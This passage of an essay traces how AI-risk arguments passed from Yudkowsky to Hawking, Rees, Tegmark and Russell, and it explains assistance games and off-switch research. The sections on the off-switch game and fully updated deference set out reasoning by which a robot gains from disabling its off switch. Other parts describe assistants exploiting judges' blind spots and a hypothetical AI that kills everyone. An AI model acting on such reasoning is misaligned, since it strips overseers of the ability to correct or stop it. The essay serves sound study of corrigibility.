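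AI has progressed rapidly since those 2024 answers, and opinion seems to have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might want a slower pace to protect jobs or computer security without expecting extinction. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only a few outspoken pioneers are worried.

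The people building the most advanced systems had also begun to speak up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. In September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

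The 1,171 signatures are not independent pieces of evidence, because the employees signed one text, work for a handful of companies and talk to one another. They also have money at stake, although it is hard to say how that affects their judgment, since a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. Unlike Hawking, they know about systems that the public has not seen.

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an appeal to safety-minded employees titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". It put him at odds with people who accept the danger but believe that careful staff do more good inside. Following his advice would also weaken the employees' warnings, because they would soon lack firsthand knowledge of the newest systems. A company that wanted to dismiss their concerns could then say, as Brooks said of Hawking and Rees, that they did not work on AI.

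## Which arguments the public heard

In 2026, employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow down automated AI research because they worried about a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. At least one singularitarian argument was therefore still being made after establishment scientists became the public faces of AI risk. Others reached the public late, in a weaker form, or not at all.

### What Yudkowsky had argued

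Yudkowsky made two very different public cases, about ten years apart. He published the first, "Staring into the Singularity", in 1996, when he was seventeen and looking forward to the Singularity. In *Sites*, an e-mail about the new essay, he offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). Popular Science, however, presented the essay as a prophecy that humanity would cease to exist when it described how the essay won over Tallinn.

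In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled that his earlier daydreams had included the galaxy and "effective immortality". Then, in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he set out the technologies and resources that would get people to the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. He and his partners founded one the following year.

Yudkowsky later disowned most of this. On his website, he told visitors to forget the word "Singularity", which had acquired "unsavory connotations", and called everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". The scientists' argument differed enormously from the one in "Staring", but Yudkowsky had made much of that change himself before Hawking signed any statement.

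The fairer comparison is with *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2008) wrote for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He first warned against picturing an AI as a kind of person. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. He argued that an AI could therefore destroy people without ill will. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but it can use your atoms for something else.

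Yudkowsky described two ways well-meaning programmers could give an AI the wrong goals. They might be wrong about what is good for people, as many honest and intelligent supporters of communism were in the nineteenth century. Or they might want the right thing but write code that does something else. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and making that happiness their basic aim. Yudkowsky objected that a program trained on smiling faces might give a tiny picture of a smile the same score as a real one. While the AI was weak, it could earn its score only by pleasing people, so its makers would see nothing wrong, but a powerful AI could cover the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces.

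Yudkowsky also thought the change from weak to powerful might be abrupt, and compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite gradually, but the reaction became self-sustaining once each fission triggered, on average, at least one more. Yudkowsky imagined each self-improvement leading to an average of either 0.9994 or 1.0006 further ones. At 0.9994, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements, but at 1.0006, about 0.12 per cent higher, it can keep growing. He introduced the comparison with Rutherford's remark about "moonshine", which Dafoe and Russell used against Etzioni ten years later.

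In the last part of the chapter, he argued that somebody had to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. If the first machine to pass that threshold could outpace every rival, its goals might determine everyone's future. A ban would not help, in his view, because a single defector could ruin it.

His institute also had a short version for busy readers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) headed one section "Indifference, Not Malice" and dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. They wrote that a good superintelligence could help to eradicate diseases, reduce nuclear risks and let people "live richer, more meaningful lives", but they did not promise eternal life. The singularitarians had therefore stated their case soberly four years before the scientists' article, but hardly any newspaper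 readers had seen it.

### The letter of January 2015

The scientists' most cautious text was an open letter of a few paragraphs, which Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed in January 2015 after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

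Parts of the letter repeat the four-author newspaper article of spring 2014 almost word for word, with some changes. The article put the eradication of "war, disease, and poverty" high on anyone's list. The letter left out war and called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". It also replaced the article's "risks" with "potential pitfalls" and dropped the sentence about the last event in human history.

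Bloomberg reported that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought such fears had harmed their field's reputation. Oren Etzioni, who was in the second group, signed it, as did Yann LeCun. They would hardly have signed a prediction of doom, so the letter needed its mild wording to get their signatures.

The stranger ideas were in a paper attached to the letter, so a journalist who read only the letter would have missed them. The paper, on research priorities, was by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Most of it concerns ordinary engineering: whether a system meets its specification, whether the specification is what people wanted, whether outsiders can tamper with the system, and whether its operators can correct it after it goes wrong. The paper also discusses the intelligence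 explosion, in a section on long-term research, and cites work by Yudkowsky's institute.

The BBC ran the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", though the letter's signatories had asked for more research and had not called for restrictions. The BBC also reported that mankind could be heading for a dark future without safeguards. The technology site CNET announced that experts had signed the letter "to protect mankind from machines". Within days, Erik Sofge of *Popular Science* replied with an open letter addressed to everyone he said such coverage had tricked into fearing AI.

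Sofge was right about the letter, but the reporters had not invented the fear. About six weeks earlier, Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Reporters knew his view, saw his signature and assumed the letter said the same. Its careful wording did little to temper the public message because its most famous signatory had just given a frightening interview.

### What Hawking said next

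That October, Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. A teacher of AI described having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class, telling students that software has no motives and only optimises a function that people wrote. The teacher complained that the press presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI", which was not what the letter said. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark 2015) reprinted the replies. Hawking agreed that the media "often misrepresent what is actually said" and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who has no grudge against ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the valley.

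Hawking's argument was Yudkowsky's argument from indifference, illustrated with a better image. A biologist then asked why an AI would compete with people, since living things compete because natural selection made them that way. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could have any goals, but he credited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the answer that a machine is more likely to achieve any goal if it survives and has more resources. A very intelligent AI would therefore probably seek both, and some of the resources might be ones that people need.

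On Reddit, Hawking gave a reason why a machine's goals might clash with human needs, which the 2014 newspaper article had not done. The argument came from the singularitarians' own circle. Omohundro had spoken on self-improving AI at the Singularity Summit in 2007, and Yudkowsky and colleagues cited him for the same point in 2010. Hawking also wrote that an intelligence explosion might produce machines that exceed human intelligence by more than human intelligence exceeds that of snails. He was more careful about dates than many singularitarians had been, and advised readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

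Another user asked about jobs. Hawking replied that everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that most could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. He thought things were moving towards the second outcome.

News outlets could choose among Hawking's answers. The Independent's headline said that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever", though its reporter correctly explained that the machines would kill by accident. Quartz's headline about the same session was on robots and inequality, so readers who saw only one of the headlines might have missed his other argument.

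Hawking went back to simpler language a year later. In October 2016 he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million institute that Huw Price directed. His speech, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, repeats whole sentences from the 2014 article with small changes. For example, he changed the claim that success in creating AI "would be" the biggest event in human history to "could be". He again left out the hope of ending war, and hoped instead that AI might undo some of the damage that industry has done to nature. He also added the danger that AI would give "the few" new ways to oppress "the many".

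Hawking warned that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, but did not mention the intelligence explosion or the ant analogy. He may have meant only that an AI's goals might not match ours, but to most listeners it must have sounded like the rebellion he had disowned on Reddit. Yudkowsky had spent years trying to stop people from thinking about AI this way, and the most famous person making his case was now encouraging it.

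ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing* reported the speech under the line "Run for the hills", and told readers that when Hawking talks about technology, "you listen", because "he knows his stuff". Silicon UK's writer thought that Hawking had "mellowed" and could now see AI's potential as well as its dangers. But in 2014 he and his co-authors had described the benefits before the risks, in nearly the same words. The writer was probably comparing the speech with earlier headlines about Hawking, which had left out the benefits.

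Computerworld later quoted Hawking using almost the same sentences. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, drawn from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, appeared in October 2018, seven months after his death. Its chapter on AI repeats nearly all his earlier points, including the intelligence explosion, the comparisons with snails and ants, autonomous weapons and an AI with a will of its own. Elsewhere in the book he predicted that some people would use genetic engineering to improve their memory, resist disease and live longer, and that unimproved humans would be unable to compete with them. So one of the four scientists did eventually discuss radical life extension, but he treated it as a political problem and expected it to come from altered genes rather than a benevolent machine.

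### Martin Rees and the post-human future

Martin Rees had compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, so he would have been the obvious scientist to make the subject respectable by cutting its cosmic side. Yet in 2015 he published essays whose outlook most newspaper readers would have found stranger than anything in the 2014 article. One, in the *Financial Times*, was titled "Cheer up, the post-human era is dawning".

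Rees argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of living brains, that ours may already be close to the limit, and that computers are not limited in this way. Since the Earth has billions of years left and the universe far longer, he expected human thought to be a brief prelude to machine thought. Machines would not need an atmosphere and might prefer to live in space, where they could build on a scale impossible on Earth and understand things as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse.

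His Cambridge circle continued the theme. In 2017 The Fountain, Trinity College's magazine, printed an article about preparing for AI. It suggested that the future of intelligence "in the cosmos" might depend on what people do now, and predicted that our grandchildren, or theirs, would live in an age "more Machinocene than Anthropocene".

Rees had no interest in Kurzweil's promise of endless life, and left it out. He liked to recall telling a group of Californian cryonics enthusiasts that he would rather end his days in an English churchyard than a Californian refrigerator, and that they then called him a "deathist". He did not hope to live to see humanity replaced, so he could treat it as a long-range and fairly cheerful forecast.

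Tegmark did much the same at greater length. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) begins with a story about a secretive team whose AI gradually takes over the world, and a later chapter discusses what life might do with the galaxies over the next billion years. Both were familiar singularitarian subjects, but Tegmark had also helped write the sober article of 2014.

The table compares these texts. The second column covers Yudkowsky's chapter and his institute's 2010 summary and, where noted, earlier writings.

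| Argument | Singularitarians | Scientists, 2014–2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Central, and possibly sudden | In the 2014 article, Hawking's Reddit answers and his book; not in the 2015 letter or the 2016 speech | Kept |
| Indifferent goals | Central | Missing in 2014; Hawking's ants in 2015; "a will of its own" in 2016 | Kept, but late and unsteadily |
| Human values as hard to specify | Central: the smiley faces | AI must "do what we want"; little on why that is difficult | Softened |
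| Radical life extension and a cosmic future | Immortality in the 1990s; an end to disease by 2008 | An end to disease and poverty; Rees and Tegmark on machines in space | Life extension mostly dropped; cosmic future kept in longer works |
| One AI taking control | The first to pull ahead may decide everything | Doubt about "whether it can be controlled at all"; Tegmark's story | Softened |
| Building Friendly AI first | The main plan | A request for research by many people | Dropped |
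| Autonomous weapons | Not part of the case | In the 2014 article and the 2016 speech | Added |
| Jobs | Not part of the case | In the 2014 article; inequality in Hawking's later answers | Added |

"Added" in the last row needs some qualification, because Vinge had predicted mass technological unemployment in 1993. But Yudkowsky did not cite unemployment as a reason to worry, and the scientists took the argument from economists, not from Vinge. Autonomous weapons became the subject of a separate campaign. In July 2015 FLI published a second open letter, which Hawking and Russell also signed, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

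### Why some arguments dropped out

The table gives little support to the idea that eminent people, or their editors, cut whatever sounded strange. In 2014 the four authors kept the intelligence explosion and even the word "singularity", which Yudkowsky had given up as an embarrassment. Rees kept the end of the human era. Prestige may even have helped them keep strange ideas, by letting Rees, as Astronomer Royal, write in the *Financial Times* what would have sounded like a cult from somebody with no degree.

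The clearest loss is the promise of immortality. Prestige is a poor explanation for that too, since Yudkowsky and colleagues had already left it out in 2010. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accuses both of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about safety. They may have been hiding it, or they may have come to think that the danger mattered more. In either case, the singularitarians themselves began changing what they told outsiders before the scientists arrived.

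Length better explains why the cosmic future appears in Rees's essays and Tegmark's book but not in a 500-word article or a letter of a few paragraphs. However, Hawking needed only seventy words, including an analogy to ants, to explain how an AI could harm people because its goals were indifferent to them. He and his co-authors could therefore have fit the cosmic future into the 2014 article if they had thought it essential.

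The number of signatories mattered as well. Four like-minded authors could agree to discuss an intelligence explosion, and Hawking needed no one's agreement when he spoke alone, but a letter for both Russell and LeCun could include only what both believed. Longer lists of signatories didn't always mean milder claims, since the 2023 statement on extinction was far more alarming and still attracted hundreds of signatures, though not LeCun's.

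Editors emphasized different points than the writers did. They repeatedly moved the end of humanity into the headline and gave less prominence to the reasoning behind it. A reader in 2015 was therefore more likely to see the conclusion of Yudkowsky's argument than its premises.

Progress in AI was probably the main reason the public debate came to include weapons and jobs. By 2014, governments were discussing weapons that pick their own targets and economists were writing about automation, regardless of Hawking's views. Both subjects received more attention as the technology spread. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) describes Russell's Reith Lectures on BBC radio that year, which covered work and warfare as well as the risk from superintelligence. The article dismisses Hawking and Musk as non-experts but takes seriously Russell's warnings about drones that could already exist. The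 nearer dangers, such as armed drones, were also easy to understand without a long chain of argument.

The scientists completely dropped only one item, the plan to build a Friendly AI first. None of the four ran an AI laboratory, so they had little reason to propose building anything, and a physicist who announced a plan to build a benevolent superintelligence would have lost the respectability that made him useful. Yudkowsky had also become gloomy about the plan. In his interview with Horgan, he imagined moving AI research into a closed Manhattan Project but saw almost no hope that anyone would do it. But the founders of OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in December 2015, with Musk's money, and the public came to know it as the business strategy of technology companies.

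The public heard almost as little of the argument about human values. Hawking's ant analogy shows what happens to people if a powerful machine has other goals, but not why it would have them when people choose its goals. The smiley-face example was meant to explain that. Someone who followed the subject only through newspapers could have read about Hawking's warnings every few months from 2014 to 2018 without learning why it might be hard to tell a machine what we want.

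## Russell's argument about wrong objectives

In November 2014, about six months after the newspaper article, Stuart Russell published the premise it had left out. Edge had just run *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to a superstitious religion. Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap drones that fly around killing people. He thought it made little difference whether terrorists, teenagers or a program sent them out, because the drones do the harm. He concluded that society should control the hardware and stop worrying about the algorithm.

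Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, replied that many arguments for alarm were indeed unconvincing, especially those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He was worried about machines that are very good at making decisions. AI researchers call a decision good if it serves the objective the designers wrote down, and Russell saw two problems with that. The objective may not match what people value, which is very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, as Omohundro had argued. Russell answered Lanier's point about hardware by arguing that a machine on the internet can reach billions of screens and most of the infrastructure people depend on.

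Four days later, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) complained that some Edge contributors had probably not had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Russell made a similar complaint, but he started from how every AI researcher works, by choosing an objective and improving a system's score on it.

### Getting exactly what you ask for

Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible. He called this the old story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. The Future of Life Institute later quoted the passage on its website.

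In a small example, a town has 100 units of resources to divide between coffee, c, and clean air, a. Its people value the result at √c + √a, so each extra unit of either is worth a little less than the one before. They do best with an even split, which gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1. If someone builds a machine and tells it to maximise only c, it puts all 100 units into coffee, and the value to the townspeople falls to 10. The machine gives up clean air only because air uses resources that could have made coffee.

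How much harm it does depends on how far it can move things from the even split:

| Units moved from air to coffee | Coffee | Air | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 49 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

If a weak machine can move only ten units, people lose half of one per cent, which they might never notice. They lose more from the fiftieth unit alone than from the first thirty together. The machine's score rises by one with every unit it moves, so its makers can't see the growing losses in the score. If they test the weak version and find it nearly harmless, they may conclude that they chose the right objective. The example involves no malice and no intelligence explosion, and an explosion would only move the machine down the table faster.

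The example depends on two assumptions, so Russell was right to say "often". Coffee and air have to compete for the same resources, and people have to care a great deal about the last few units of air. If they valued only the total, c + a, every split would be equally good.

People also notice bad results and change the objective, as software companies do all the time. Russell therefore needed his second point, about machines that keep themselves running. He later summarised it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that only maximises coffee has a reason to prevent its owners from switching it off, even if its objective doesn't include its own survival.

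### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Russell doesn't think designers can fix the objective by adding clean air and then whatever else they forgot. Quanta Magazine (2020) reported his view that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what they all are. In *Human Compatible* he proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and learn about them from what people do.

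Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley had already expressed this idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which described a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity, θ, that only the person can see. The robot begins with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. It does not adopt the person's desires as its own, so if it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person rather than want coffee itself.

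Their game builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that Russell had helped to develop, in which a program works out someone's goals from their behaviour. The older method assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that acting this way can be a bad way to teach. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this would probably infer a strong liking for paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but can show the robot that the two are nearly equal in value. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

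Researchers now usually call such models assistance games. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used one to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its plan being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, only a good plan goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because it can learn from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

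But people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p. That beats acting at once only when p is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about its plan. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only to someone who is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it were 95% sure of its plan, the person would have to be right more than 95% of the time before it would defer.

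Sometimes people would want a machine not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and thought it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a machine might come to regard adults as unfit to use the switch too.

Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot doubt everything. In the model, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A robot that is too sure of itself has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and is too inefficient to be worth having.

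### What the critics found

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey showed that a robot can lose its incentive to accept shutdown if programmers make a mistake in its model of what people might want. Carey thought it safer to rely on one small component that engineers can check than on a whole set of probabilities being right. Russell acknowledged the difficulty in his book, with an example that Slate Star Codex repeats. A robot has good evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents each, but the person actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't learn this from any amount of evidence if its designers never allowed for the possibility, but if they allow for every possibility, it learns only what the person wanted at one particular minute in one particular room.

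Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI raised a more basic objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. As a fourth choice, the robot could disable the switch, study people until it knows what they want, and then act. In the numerical example, a robot that could find out for itself whether the plan is good would expect to get the full 6, which is more than 6 − 10p for any person who ever makes a mistake. This may do no harm if the robot's conclusions about people are correct, but if they are wrong, people have lost their chance to stop it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, hears that it is red, kills everyone and starts making red paperclips.

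Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted the gap at the end of their off-switch paper. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information may have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. They left the problem to future work.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, sent a draft of his explanation to both sides and published their replies. Russell thought MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He wrote that the AI in the story is certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that the AI need not be certain. It will stop gathering evidence once it expects more evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it, and it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far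 from real human values.

Russell also argued that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI's final goal gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without it. That is true, but Russell was measuring the error by how much value is lost. As the example of coffee and air shows, an objective could include 999 of the thousand things people care about and still be disastrous if the missing one were air. Russell and Yudkowsky's main disagreement is about whether a learning machine would find the missing item. Alexander declined to judge between them, but saw that their dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of people that nobody can correct.

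They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. MIRI argued that nobody knows how to put this kind of uncertainty into a modern neural network, which learns by adjusting itself towards whatever its trainers reward. Russell replied that this applies only to deep learning, which future systems might combine with methods that people can program directly. He may turn out to be right, but the leading systems of 2026 still rely on deep learning.

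Philosophers have questioned the assumptions behind the mathematics. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the off-switch result resembles a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by getting free information. His proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update beliefs correctly, and Neth gives reasons to doubt that an AI would do either. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, and an AI designed to be especially careful about worst cases might avoid information that could mislead it.

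Neth also drops the assumption that the machine understands people perfectly, using an example from *Human Compatible*. An assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. In the second case, Rob would do better not to ask if the chance of misreading her yes or no is more than about 1.2%. Since such a small chance of error can remove the machine's reason to obey, that reason is a weak safeguard.

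An older doubt is whether people have consistent preferences for a machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which preferences someone has, but not about whether human values fit on a single scale. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tries to account for people who reason imperfectly and can't always compare their options.

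Russell has answered a cruder version of the complaint, that he wants to install his own values in machines. He told Gardels, the editor of the American magazine Noema, that this is the mistake he warns against. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him as saying he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for every person on Earth if necessary. When people's preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, but he thinks that is equally true of the United Nations or Microsoft. This is a good answer to people who ask whose values he would choose, but it doesn't help with someone who wants incompatible things or whose preferences the machine has changed. Russell himself has raised the worry about changed preferences, saying that social media programs might make their users easier to please.

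### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years researchers tested these ideas only on tiny problems, with around ten possible goals and unrealistic tasks such as collecting gemstones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, tested them on a far larger problem in the building game Minecraft. An AI assistant has to help a player build a house from a plan without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses.

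A standard training method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next move, and used these predictions to plan ahead. Working with a simulated player, the new assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

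In one failed attempt, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warned in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the player from building. The objective left out the player's contribution, much as the coffee machine owner's objective left out air.

The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful helpers on problems far too big to solve exactly. It provides little evidence about control, since no assistant in Minecraft had an off switch to protect. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with the full training that companies give chatbots, in which people rate the answers. They have suggested replacing that training with a setup in which one language model plays a person with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant has completed it. They expect this to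 reduce deception, because fooling the simulated person wouldn't fool the judge. But the judge could have blind spots too, and a capable assistant might learn to exploit them.

Work in 2026 has remained mostly theoretical or limited to small settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person and an assistant who play the same game many times. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant might have to guess it. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helps to build one of two block shapes without knowing which the person wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines what an AI should do when people ask it to stop, and relaxes the requirement so that it applies only in specified circumstances. Twelve years after the reply on Edge, researchers are still developing Russell's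 remedy, but it has not become the usual way to train AI.

### *Human Compatible* and present harms

Many more people encountered the argument in Russell's book than in these papers. Scott Alexander, reviewing it on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, admired it most for making the risk from superintelligence "not sound weird". He could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along without ever being startled. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had explored a series of outrageous scenarios, such as an AI that turns the whole Earth into computing hardware. Russell mentions such things but doesn't dwell on them, and his index has no entry for "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single agent in control of the world. He prefers the example of a household robot called Robbie, which shops and books appointments for Harriet and sometimes misunderstands her.

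Russell could keep a calm tone because he was arguing for a weaker claim than Bostrom's. He starts with problems readers already know from the news, such as biased algorithms and social media, and presents them as early cases of machines pursuing what somebody specified instead of what people want. He then says that more capable machines will have the same fault. This approach suits his argument because the fault is the same in every case and only the amount of harm changes.

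Alexander was less happy with Russell's evidence. He thought forged videos, biased algorithms and automation had done less damage than the headlines suggested. He also cited studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not push viewers towards extremism, though older versions of its software may have been worse. He granted that Russell's own text included most of these doubts, but thought a careless reader would miss them.

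Some present harms don't support the argument, even if they are serious. A program used to forge a video of a politician does exactly what its user wants, so the objective is not at fault. Social media is a much better example. A company tells a program to maximise clicks or viewing time, and leaves out the viewers' state of mind. Russell and Alexander read the evidence differently on whether the damage has been large, but the problem has the structure Russell described in 2014.

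### What was new, and whom he credited

Both parts of Russell's argument were old by 2014. Wiener warned about giving machines the wrong purpose in 1960, and Yudkowsky's smiley-face example and Omohundro's argument about self-preservation both date from 2008. Russell's remedy also had a precedent in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which proposed that an AI treat its programmers' statements about its goals as fallible evidence of what those goals should be.

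Russell was fairly generous with credit, though less so to Yudkowsky than to others. In his Edge reply he complained that contributors were ignoring "the more substantial arguments proposed by Omohundro, Bostrom, and others", without naming Yudkowsky. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with Wiener and cites Bostrom on the long-term stakes. "The Off-Switch Game" credits Omohundro with the point about self-preservation and describes its model as similar in spirit to one published in 2015 by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues. A specialist could follow these references back to MIRI, but someone who read only the Edge reply would not have learned that Yudkowsky was involved.

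Russell added something of his own. His sentence about n variables is short enough to quote and general enough to cover a vacuum cleaner. His textbook with Peter Norvig had already described one that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, and therefore does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. He also faulted the way his whole field defined success, whereas Yudkowsky had mostly warned about what a particular team might build. AI researchers could easily have ignored an outsider who told them they had the wrong goal. Russell also turned a loose idea about uncertain goals into a model in which several other researchers soon proved theorems and found mistakes.

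By 2025 Russell disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether the danger could be avoided. In December he told the journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that his work was "a way of building AI systems that are happy to be turned off". Yudkowsky and Soares had just published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but Russell thought people could make a machine that is both superintelligent and safe by "a long, narrow, difficult technology path". He said that companies were not following it.

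Russell had changed his mind more about regulation than about his argument. In 2014 he had written that regulating basic research seemed infeasible and misdirected. Now he wanted governments to require proof of safety, and two months earlier he had signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence. He told Whitworth that the head of one AI company, whom he would not name, thought only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would bring effective regulation.

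Russell also suggested that people should accept a chance of extinction no higher than one in 100 million, and said that AI was 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That multiple was too low by the estimate of Google's chief executive, who had put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, or ten million times Russell's limit.

Some of what he said that month now looks wrong. He suspected that language models had more or less plateaued and doubted that AI helped much even with routine programming, shortly before a year in which it improved rapidly at both mathematics and software. His case for regulation didn't depend on that forecast, because he expected machines more capable than people to arrive eventually, even if investors lost patience first. He hoped a crash would give researchers a decade to redirect the technology.

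## What became of the earlier spokespeople

On 6 December 2012, sixteen months before Hawking and his co-authors published their article, the Singularity Institute sold its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. Ray Kurzweil had helped to found the university, a Californian school for business and political leaders. Singularity University (2012) announced that it had also bought the institute's brand and web address, and would widen the conference to cover energy, medicine and the other subjects it taught.

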